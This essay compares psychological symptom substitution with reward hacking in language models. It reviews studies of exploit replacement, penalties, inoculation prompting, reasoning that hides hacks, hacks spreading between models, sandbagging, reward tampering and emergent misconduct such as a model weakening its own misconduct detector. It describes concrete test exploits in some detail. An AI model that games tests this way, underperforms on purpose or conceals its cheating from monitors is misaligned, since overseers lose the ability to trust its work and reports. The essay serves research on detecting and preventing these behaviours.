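Researchers can stop partway through training an AI model, copy it exactly, and continue training each copy under a different reward. Because the copies have the same history, later differences between them must come from the new rewards or from chance. Nobody can make this comparison with rats or patients, because they can't be copied.

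Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*) used copies of a language model to run what is probably the closest AI counterpart to blocking one member of a response class. They trained the model to solve programming problems. Its proxy reward was the fraction of tests its program passed in an incomplete set. They used a complete set, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the program worked.

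The incomplete tests had three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeded. It could end the test run before any test had failed. It could also add a settings file that changed how the testing tool behaved. These exploits use quite different code, but they belong to one response class because they all earn the same reward. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the incomplete tests and below 10 percent on the complete ones.

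### Closing two exploits out of three

After about 180 training steps, 40 percent of the model's programs were hacks. The researchers then copied the model. For three copies, they closed two of the three weaknesses in the tests, leaving a different one open for each. Other copies got tests with all three weaknesses closed, a correct reward based on the complete tests, or a random reward. The instructions did not mention the change.

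The researchers also measured whether the model could recognize a hack. They showed it a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it might pass without working. Two other models graded the answers. The recognition rate, the share of hacks for which the model gave clear, specific answers to all three questions, was 74 percent when the researchers made the copies.

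| Reward for the copy | Hack rate afterward | Recognition rate afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, all three weaknesses open | About 65% | 78% |
| Only the equality weakness open | 61% through that weakness | Not reported |
| Only the settings-file weakness open | 54% through that weakness | Not reported |
| Only the early-exit weakness open | 49% through that weakness | Not reported |
| All three weaknesses closed | Not reported | 73% |
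| Correct reward | 3% | 71% |
| Random reward | 4 to 7% | About 15% |

In each copy with only one exploit left open, that exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the hacks. Part of the increase in its use would have happened anyway, because hacking was still growing when the researchers made the copies. With all three exploits open, hacking reached about 65 percent, or an average of 22 percent per exploit if each hack used only one. When only one exploit was open, its rate averaged 55 percent, so closing the other two made it about two and a half times as common as it would otherwise have been.

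Total hacking hardly changed. The published percentages imply that between 54 and 72 percent of the programs in these copies were hacks, compared with 65 percent under the original tests. Sprague and Horner saw a similar shift when they blocked single problem behaviors, but they could not compare each student with an identical untreated one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about unknown exploits. The copy with all three weaknesses closed would be the best place to look for a fourth, but Beigi and colleagues report only its recognition rate. They also don't identify the other 9 to 15 percent of hacks in the partly closed copies. Those could be new exploits or faulty programs that an incomplete set of tests failed to catch.

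### Correcting the reward, then restoring the flaw

Under the correct reward, hacking fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent. The share of programs that passed both sets of tests rose toward 49 percent. The model could still recognize hacks almost as well as before.

An analyst might compare that ability to a repressed wish that keeps its energy after the symptom has gone. But the recognition rate measures knowledge, and a programming teacher could explain every one of these hacks without using any. If the model had needed another outlet, some other hack should have replaced the old ones. The hack rate counts any program that passes the incomplete tests without working, however it does so, and it stayed at 3 percent. (It would miss a program that fooled the complete tests too.)

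The researchers trained one copy on the correct reward for 80 steps and then restored the original flawed tests. Hacking climbed back to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. This is fast relearning rather than resurgence, because the hacks were earning rewards again.

The comparison with 164 steps exaggerates the effect somewhat, since an untrained model also had to get better at programming. A fairer comparison would use a model that had trained for equally long but never hacked. It is also unclear how much the preserved ability to recognize hacks contributed to the return of hacking. The random reward reduced that ability to about 15 percent, but the researchers did not restore the flawed tests for that copy to see whether hacking returned more slowly. Removing the internal activity associated with recognition lowered hacking by 26 percentage points, though ordinary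 failures rose.

### Penalizing every hack

A reward penalty leaves the exploit available but lowers the reward for using it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine numbers to reach a target. The model receives a puzzle file and a test file and returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that anything passes, or change the puzzle. One model that could not reach 57 changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

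The researchers first trained several models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. Those few examples were enough for one of the models to cheat on 96 percent of puzzles after reinforcement learning. The researchers then repeated that model's reinforcement learning, subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 that a hack would otherwise earn. All three penalties kept hacking below 20 percent, and the largest worked best. The model also kept improving at solving the puzzles honestly.

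The researchers penalized any answer that passed the returned test without solving the original puzzle, however it did so, so a new kind of hack could not have escaped notice. But they applied the penalty from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model hardly ever cheated. They therefore showed that a penalty can stop a hack from becoming common, which may be easier than removing one that is already common.

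The success of these penalties is a little surprising, because even the largest left a hack worth 0.25. The explanation probably lies in how the training procedure uses rewards. It strengthens the attempts that earn more than the model's average on the same problem and weakens the rest. What matters is whether a hack earns more than an honest attempt. Suppose a hack is worth 1, a detector catches a fraction *d* of hacks and deducts *p* from each, and the model solves the problem in a fraction *q* of its honest attempts. On average a hack earns 1 − *dp* and an honest attempt earns *q*, so hacking pays when:

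*q* < 1 − *dp*

In Countdown-Code the detector catches every hack, so *d* is 1. With the largest penalty, hacking still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any puzzle that the model solves less than a quarter of the time. With the smallest penalty, that threshold is three quarters. But when the researchers removed the cheating examples from the initial training data, the model learned to solve about 78 percent of the puzzles and hardly ever cheated. If this explanation is right, the hacks that remained under the penalties should have been mostly on the hardest puzzles, but Khalifa and colleagues did not report whether they were.

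### Effects on hacks that nobody penalized

The researchers also tested the trained models on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, where the typical hack took a different form. One model, asked to add up the squares of a list of numbers, wrote a program that returned the expected answers for two visible tests, 6 and 14, and returned 0 for everything else.

The penalty also reduced these hacks. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode as the penalty increased. Training had not penalized memorized answers, so this is favorable response covariation.

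The model had cheated on only 3 percent of such HumanEval programs before any of this training, and the penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase from that rate. The model that checked for cheating was looking specifically for answers that the program had copied from the visible tests or fixed in advance, so it might have missed more inventive cheating.

Other researchers have found that an increase in one hack can lead to an increase in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the others more often. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the researchers asked them to hack. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* likewise reports that success with one exploit generally helped models discover and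 use another.

Training a model on one exploit can teach it a general habit of looking for others, and blocking that exploit later can shift the model to whichever ones still work. These results suggest that exploits don't simply compete for a fixed share of behavior.

### When honest work earns too little

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed a hack disappear and return in another form without being penalized. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their programs. Neither model's instructions suggested overwriting it.

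During roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the test but included real checks, which their own programs then failed. This earned little reward, so they went back to attempting the problems, which were too hard. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the test, this time replacing the checks with commands that only printed something and so could not fail. Both models followed this sequence in all five repetitions.

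The return resembles resurgence, except that the early hacks were rarely rewarded and the later ones were. Wu and Tang thought it happened because honest solutions earned too little reward, so they gave the models easier problems. One model kept solving these honestly, but the other, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could influence each training step. Both models went back to rewriting tests sooner when the limit was lower.

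The inequality above gives the same result. With no penalty, a successful hack earns more than an honest attempt does on average, on any problem the model sometimes fails. This difference grows as problems get harder. A hack may also never appear during training if honest attempts already earn nearly the full reward.

Wu and Tang then tried several remedies. The best one reduced the reward for an attempt when the model's internal activity resembled its representation of taking a shortcut. Hacking fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent in one model and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in the other. A simpler penalty, based on whether another model classified an attempt as exploiting the test, lowered the rates to 31.6 and 23.6 percent. The researchers measured only test rewriting, so they would not have noticed a different exploit. They also measured real ability on LeetCode problems where the models could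 not change the test. The first model solved 12 percent of these after training with the best remedy, compared with 1.2 percent after training without a remedy and 15.2 percent after training with no access to the test.

### When the detector makes mistakes

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares remedies for reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, another small model. The researchers first reported the coding part of this benchmark in December 2025. The model could replace the real test function by defining its own version. Without any remedy, it learned to do this within about 100 training steps and ended up hacking 79 percent of the time.

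With a perfect detector, penalizing hacks reduced hacking to about zero, while dropping detected hacks from training left it at 0.9 percent. The runs that dropped hacks also produced a growing number of programs that solved the problem but still replaced the test function. These programs kept their full reward because they worked and so did not count as hacks. Penalizing hacks seemed to protect better against this related behavior than dropping them did.

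When the researchers then made the detector wrong 10 percent of the time, one of three penalty runs ended in substantial hacking. In that run, the detector missed enough hacks that a hack earned an average of 0.8 points, while an honest but incorrect program earned 0.5. Training therefore favored the hack on problems the model could rarely solve. A larger penalty would have corrected this, but it would also have punished honest programs more severely whenever the detector mistook them for hacks.

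The benchmark could only partly reveal new hacks, because the researchers counted a hack only when the model supplied its own test function. They would have recorded any other exploit as an ordinary wrong answer. However, the penalized models also did well on problems without the loophole. Those trained with a perfect detector solved more of these problems than a model trained without any loophole, which makes a large unnoticed hack unlikely. In a few runs with weaker detectors, the model's answers seemed to change in ways that made hacks harder to spot.

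*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which uses the same model in three settings, proposes that the model in such experiments should still have room to improve at the real task after the loophole is gone. Otherwise a remedy could look successful simply because the model had nothing left to learn.

### Asking for the hack during training

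In inoculation prompting, developers add a training instruction that permits or requests the hack, rather than blocking or penalizing it. They remove the instruction before using the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as changing the training prompts to justify the unwanted behavior explicitly. The model still learns to hack, but it should learn to do so only when the instruction is present, much as Billy's good behavior depended on whether his father was home.

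In Countdown-Code, models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time with the instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it. But honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, inoculation gave modest protection that varied widely between runs, from models that hacked little afterward to models that had learned the hack almost completely.

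The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference. The Countdown-Code instruction named the exact loophole. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, the most protective instruction also named the exact loophole, but it reduced coding performance the most. A developer who can describe a loophole that precisely could often close it instead.

Inoculation still rewards the original hack, so training puts less pressure on the model to find another. But the hack may return if a user writes something similar to the training instruction.

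### Adding penalties as new hacks appear

Developers often deal with hacks one at a time. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a cycle in which a designer trains a system, watches what it does, and edits the reward by hand. For instance, a reward for average traffic speed could lead cars to block highway on-ramps, which the designer would then have to discourage. *SimHack* (2026) cites reports from the AI company Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed.

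In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle. They trained a model to write replies to counseling clients and, in a separate run, short stories. A second model provided the reward by predicting which replies or stories people would prefer. Every five training steps, a third model read 32 samples, looked for undesirable habits that seemed to be raising the score, and could add one penalty. Each penalty subtracted half a point from any reply that showed the habit.

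In the counseling run, the third model added 20 penalties between steps 5 and 187. They covered habits such as asking several questions at once, telling clients what they had realized before the clients said it themselves, and explaining at length why a breathing exercise works. Someone who saw only this list might conclude that each penalized habit had been replaced by another.

Training without penalties produced the same habits more often. By the end, over 90 percent of the unpenalized model's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. So the penalties do not seem to have created most of these habits. The third model was finding, one at a time, habits that would probably have developed anyway.

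Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. With penalties, it rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered "Okay", probably the one that the third model added at step 47. The third model had already penalized five other habits by then, but those penalties apparently did not affect how often replies began with "Okay".

The list includes only habits that the third model noticed. As an independent check, the researchers used ratings of simulated counseling sessions, from 1 to 6. The unpenalized model's score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the penalized model's peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The third model also gave these ratings, but two other models ranked the results the same way. The penalized model's score still fell slightly, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed.

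Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward. They retrained the preference model on about 15,000 additional pairs in which only the worse reply showed any of the penalized habits. Training against the repaired reward still led to hacking, and most of the penalties found in that run were different from the earlier ones. One was for replies that were too short, such as "Night." The repair may have made the preference model mark down padding so heavily that it scored short replies too highly.

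This looks more like replacement, but the researchers did not repeat the original run to see how much the list changes by chance. The third model samples only a few replies and describes their faults in its own words, so two runs with the same reward might produce rather different lists.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as financial regulations. Whenever the model found a profitable loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and plans that broke the rule earned nothing. The model kept finding new loopholes, partly because the added rules often forbade a particular plan without fixing the underlying weakness. But the scoring also encouraged novelty by giving extra reward to plans that beat the previous best. The model might have stopped finding new loopholes if ordinary compliance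 had been rewarded just as well.

### What separates replacement from suppression

The experiments differ in whether a profitable alternative remained and in whether the researchers could have seen one.

| Experiment | Did another rewarded hack remain? | Could the researchers have seen a new kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues, two exploits closed | Yes, the third | Yes | Replacement |
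| Beigi and colleagues, correct reward | None known | In part | Suppression |
| Khalifa and colleagues, penalties | Yes, but with a reduced reward | Yes, during training | Suppression |
| Qwen3-4B benchmark, perfect detector and penalty | None known | In part | Suppression |
| Wu and Tang, best remedy | Unknown | No | Partial suppression |
| Baldo and colleagues, evolving penalties | Yes, until the next penalty | Yes, every five steps | Fewer hacks overall |
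| Baldo and colleagues, repaired reward | Yes | Yes | Mostly different hacks |

Suppressing some reward hacks does not always make the remaining ones more common. Closing two exploits in Beigi's experiment greatly increased the third, but penalizing five habits in Baldo's did not noticeably affect the habit of beginning replies with "Okay." This is probably because a program needs only one exploit to pass its tests, while a counseling reply can begin with "Okay," ask three questions and explain a breathing exercise. Each of these habits can add to the reward, so removing one doesn't create a need for another. Developers can therefore expect replacement mainly among hacks that achieve the same result.

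The other condition is that detection misses the alternative. Khalifa's detector covered every exploit because it judged only the outcome. Developers can seldom do this, because if they could reliably recognize a correct answer, they could simply reward it, so they usually have to look for particular kinds of cheating. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that remedies typically require knowing beforehand what is distorting the reward, or make a single repair without monitoring what happens later.

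A developer can sometimes detect unknown hacks without knowing the right answer to the task. In Countdown-Code, every hack requires the model to change something in the files it was supposed to leave alone, so simply comparing the files before and after would catch them all. When hacks share no such step, the model can get more reward from an exploit that is new to the detector, or from a version of the old one that no longer looks like a hack.

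## Concealment and other untargeted changes in trained AI models

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that goes on to cheat may first write that it will. A developer can penalize either the cheating or a visible sign of it, such as a stated intention in the reasoning. Penalizing the cheating lowers the reward for it, but penalizing only the sign leaves the reward for unannounced cheating unchanged.

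According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalizing models for announcing their hacks left some hacking in place and made it harder to see. Similarly, a doctor who scolds patients for mentioning their drinking will hear less about it. In such a case the hack itself is the untargeted behavior, because the penalty applied only to the announcement, and nothing has replaced the hack. Penalizing the hack itself can have a similar result if the detector misses some hacks, much as Bandura expected a punished teenager to turn to offenses that were harder to detect.

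### Prohibitions and written reasoning

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested prohibitions instead of penalties. They trained four small models (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, one of Llama 3.1 and one of Gemma 3) on difficult programming problems, using tests with the same three weaknesses as in Beigi's experiment. The instructions described the weaknesses and came in five versions, ranging from a request to exploit them to a prohibition on doing so. A successful hack earned the same reward under all five.

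All four models learned to hack. The share of programs that passed the flawed tests rose during training, while the share that passed a stricter check stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced hacking but did not prevent it. This isn't surprising, because honest attempts at such hard problems earned almost no reward.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reasoning that accompanied each hack as revealing the hack, omitting it, or presenting it as legitimate. The table gives the percentage of hacks that the reasoning revealed.

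| Position taken in the instructions | Larger Qwen | Smaller Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| Only passing the tests matters | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| No position | 2 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not hack | 1 | 0 | 4 | 89 |
| Do not hack; only dangerously misaligned AIs would | 1 | 2 | 59 | 90 |

Prohibiting hacking can make a model's reasoning less informative, but it doesn't do so in every model, and a harsher prohibition isn't always worse. The effect was clearest in the smaller Qwen model, whose reasoning revealed nearly every hack when the instructions were neutral about hacking and none when they prohibited it. But the larger Qwen model's reasoning left out most hacks even without a prohibition, and Gemma's revealed about nine in ten despite one. Llama's reasoning revealed far more hacks under the harsher prohibition than under the milder one.

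Under the harsher prohibition, the smaller Qwen model's reasoning presented 61 percent of its hacks as legitimate. Hu and colleagues checked whether training had made the model forget what a hack was. In multiple-choice questions about programs in general, the model still identified the exploits as hacks, but when the question was about a program it might write, it was more likely to answer that the same exploit would prevent hacking.

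The researchers call this rationalization, and an analyst might agree. But training could produce it even if the model had no motive to hide anything. The procedure strengthens everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including the reasoning. If a model usually follows instructions, it may be more likely to write a forbidden hack after writing an excuse for it, and training would then strengthen both. The reward for reasoning depended only on its format, not its content.

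In a second experiment, the models learned about the exploits from extra training documents, and the instructions did not mention hacking. In their reasoning, both Qwen models left out or disguised about 30 percent of their hacks, while Llama and Gemma left out or disguised nearly all of theirs. Gemma had revealed most of its hacks in the first experiment. When instructions describe a hack, a model may discuss it only because it is discussing the instructions. The results show that a model's reasoning can omit a hack even if nobody has penalized or prohibited anything.

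Prohibitions also have limited effects on models that have finished training. Rogero reproduces 2025 figures from METR, which evaluates AI models. The hacking rate was 80 percent with the original instructions, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. All of METR's figures are multiples of five, so each could come from as few as 20 attempts, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

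### Hacks that pass from one model to another

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a hack could spread to models they had not trained to hack. They gave 14 models example programs that one of the trained Qwen models had written for other problems. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85 percent of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 percent. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4 percent, and several smaller models also stayed near zero.

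GPT-5.5 rarely produced a hack on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and the researchers returned the error report and let it try again, it produced a hack in about a quarter of these cases. This resembles a move down Bandura's hierarchy of responses, and a developer who tests only first attempts would miss it.

A separate model that reviewed the programs blocked most of the hacks, but it also rejected some genuine solutions. Showing the reviewer that a program had passed the flawed tests usually made it accept more hacks.

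### When the reasoning stops mentioning something

It is hard to tell whether reasoning that no longer appears has stopped or has only become invisible. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) encountered this problem with the company's o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They compared how often a version from before safety training and the released version reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

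In a test where the model could falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In another test, a high score would have prevented the model's release, so the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. The reasoning increased from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in that test, and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In an impossible programming task, the reasoning hardly changed.

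Without the second test, the first result would look like a complete success. Even for that result, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not say whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing that reasoning down. Its behavior improved either way, at least in that test. But if its good behavior still depended on being watched, it might behave worse when it appeared to be unwatched.

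A penalty with a different purpose may also make reasoning less informative. Developers often deduct points when a model's text differs too much from what it would have written before training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, compared training runs with and without this deduction at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). With the deduction, one model hacked about as often as without it, but its reasoning more often worked toward an honest solution before it wrote a program that cheated. This may be because a short hack loses few points, while a long passage of unfamiliar reasoning loses more. The researchers made only a few comparisons and did not claim to have established the cause.

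AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found the same problem in finished models. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks with rules about which systems they could attack, and every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. When AISI asked them about it afterward, they described it as wrong less than half the time. But missing reasoning was not always evidence of concealment, because Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it writes before each action and rarely wrote any reasoning for the action AISI classified as cheating.

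To find out whether a penalty has reduced hacking, a developer has to check the model's actions, as the detector in Countdown-Code did. If the developer counts only the hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning, penalizing those mentions can look as successful as penalizing the hacks themselves.

### Misconduct that nobody rewarded

Training can change behaviors far removed from its purpose. Rogero describes how OpenAI used a reward meant to give a model a "nerdy" personality. Replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then trained other models on the first model's outputs, and they also began to mention these creatures more often. This change was untargeted but is easy to explain, because the reward unintentionally favored goblins.

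*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reports a change that is harder to explain. According to the commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a model information about reward hacks and trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used in its own training. At the point in training when the model learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims and to reason about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers had it work on the study's code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting its own misconduct.

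Hacking and the other misconduct increased together, and preventing the model from hacking also prevented the other misconduct. This is response covariation, but in the opposite direction from symptom substitution, in which the other misconduct would increase when hacking stopped. When hacks worked in only half of the training tasks, the effect was roughly half as large.

The researchers also tried standard safety training, which rewards a model for conversational replies that people prefer. Afterward, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with software tools.

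The misconduct on agent tasks had appeared before the safety training, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported only that it persisted afterward. It would have had to increase to count as a substitute for the behavior that the training had suppressed in conversation. More varied safety training did reduce the misconduct on agent tasks, which suggests that the first version had covered too few situations.

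Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a similar limitation without reward hacking. They first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies. Harmful answers almost disappeared from ordinary tests, but when the instructions asked for answers as computer code, the rate was 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate in ordinary tests.

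The ratio is large, but the difference is only between about ten harmful answers and one, because the researchers collected 2,400 answers in all, 100 from each of three trained models to each of eight questions. Mixing the two kinds of training material left a much larger problem. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22 percent of the time with the code instruction and less than 0.4 percent without it.

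Dubiński and colleagues also found that in inoculation prompting, an instruction meant to contain one behavior can later bring out others. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they used the same instruction with unrelated questions, between 12 and 22 percent of the model's answers were harmful, depending on which model had written the training examples.

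### Reports of hacking without wider misconduct

Other researchers have not consistently found the spread from hacking to wider misconduct that Anthropic reported. Golechha and colleagues trained four openly available models, two sizes each of Olmo and GPT-OSS. When the instructions described the hacks, all four learned to use them, but their wider misconduct varied. In one test, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules. The larger Olmo did so in 27 percent of trials after one training run, while the larger GPT-OSS showed little increase in misconduct on any test.

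The results also varied between training runs of the same model. When the smaller Olmo learned about the hacks from documents, it framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials after one run and 39 percent after another. In a version of the experiment that combined the documents with instructions describing the hacks, the larger GPT-OSS showed significantly less misconduct than before. A researcher who trained only one model once could have reported a large effect, a small one or an improvement.

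Schoen and Nitishinskaya's report on o3 is also contrary evidence, but weaker than it first appears. The model often took misaligned actions in their tests, yet they found no sign that it had adopted a generally malicious character. It also showed no misconduct in the two Anthropic tests they ran. However, successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the training they studied, so if wider misconduct develops from successful hacking, this model had little opportunity to develop it.

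Selective publication may also exaggerate how often hacking leads to other misconduct, as it may in the experiments on response covariation.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did find the spread in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. They ran each version of the training four or five times and included controls in which the cheats did not work. Misconduct increased only in the runs where the model learned to hack.

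The spread disappeared when the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, even though the model still hacked. In another version, Jose and Stastny left the instructions unchanged and first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described hacking as useful to developers. The model then expressed approval of hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it showed more misconduct than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on an index of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. A model's stated opinion of a behavior therefore did not reliably predict what else would change with it.

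A further experiment suggests where the link between hacking and other misconduct comes from. Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents that associated reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results. After the model learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that hadn't seen the documents, and training on the documents alone had little effect.

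The behavioral account has trouble explaining this result, because nobody had rewarded the consequentialist answers, so they did not form a response class with hacking. The two changed together because the training documents had linked them. Human writing may link cheating to other misconduct in the same way, since characters who cheat in stories usually behave badly in other ways too. This would explain why an instruction that made hacking acceptable prevented the spread to other misconduct. A shared reward can explain why one hack replaces another, but not why a model that cheats on tests would also frame a colleague.

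### When developers reduce one kind of misconduct

Most of these experiments taught a model to misbehave and then looked for other changes. Training a model out of a misbehavior and then looking for other changes is a more direct test of symptom substitution. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The early tasks rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they wanted to hear, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. A final task, which they used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that set its reward.

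The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. After the researchers trained away the sycophancy, reward tampering decreased substantially, although not to zero. Symptom substitution would predict an increase. Because the original behavior was so rare, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a developer removes a common one.

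Training aimed at good behavior can also have wider benefits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements in areas the training had not covered. Similarly, some children became better adjusted after they stopped wetting the bed.

### How far the comparison with patients holds

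Researchers can copy a model and give the two copies opposite beliefs, which a therapist cannot do with a patient. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) trained one copy on documents in which automatic graders preferred one style of programming and European law required another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies showed how far the model favored the grader over the law, regardless of the style it would have used anyway. As o3's training progressed, its copies increasingly favored the grader.

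Control copies also prevent some mistakes about causes. One of Golechha's models became slightly more prone to misconduct even when it was trained with all the hacks disabled. Without that control, the researchers would have attributed the whole increase in misconduct to hacking, as a clinician might have blamed behavior therapy for new tics.

Repeating the training helps show how much of a result is due to chance. But five runs of one Llama model are more like treating one patient five times than treating five patients, so they aren't a representative sample of models. Golechha's results show that another model might respond differently.

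Researchers can also record everything a model writes and does during a test, whereas a therapist relies on a patient's memory and honesty for what happens between appointments. Researchers can go back to the record and count a behavior they had not thought to look for, which Baker, Hanley and Mathews could not do for their patient's possible complaints of illness. They still cannot be sure from the record why the model acted as it did, because the model's reasoning may omit or misdescribe the hack.

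Training also differs from therapy in that it directly alters the numbers inside a model that determine its behavior. A therapist has no comparable way to adjust a patient's brain, and instead changes the patient's circumstances or offers advice, which alter the brain through the patient's own learning. Because many of a model's behaviors depend on the same numbers, an adjustment that makes one hack less likely may also change other behaviors. Such a change is a side effect of the adjustment, not an attempt to compensate for losing the hack.

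A substitute also usually has less time to develop in a model than in a patient. A patient keeps learning after treatment ends, and may develop an eating disorder or lose a spouse a year later. A trained model usually stays the same until someone trains it again, although the text it is given can change what it does. Researchers studying models therefore avoid many coincidences that complicate follow-up studies of patients, but they can't observe a substitute that would take a year of ordinary life to appear.

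Another limit is that a model may have learned its behavior from human writing. If hacking spreads to other misconduct because the two are linked in that writing, the result may reflect what people have written about cheats rather than how cheating affects a person. A model trained on enough psychoanalytic case histories might even produce a replacement symptom because the histories describe such symptoms.

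The comparison is most useful for replacement among hacks that earn the same reward. When Beigi and colleagues closed two exploits, the third became more common because it still earned the reward, and explaining the change doesn't require an inner conflict. Højmark's result is still compatible with a hidden cause that several hacks share, such as a general tendency to do whatever a grader rewards. Psychoanalysts were right that different symptoms can have a common cause, but Freud's theory also requires a wish, a prohibition and energy that persists when the symptom is blocked. None of these experiments provides evidence of those three things.

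A psychoanalyst who replies that people, unlike models, have conflicts may be right, but would need evidence of the conflict other than the replacement symptom.
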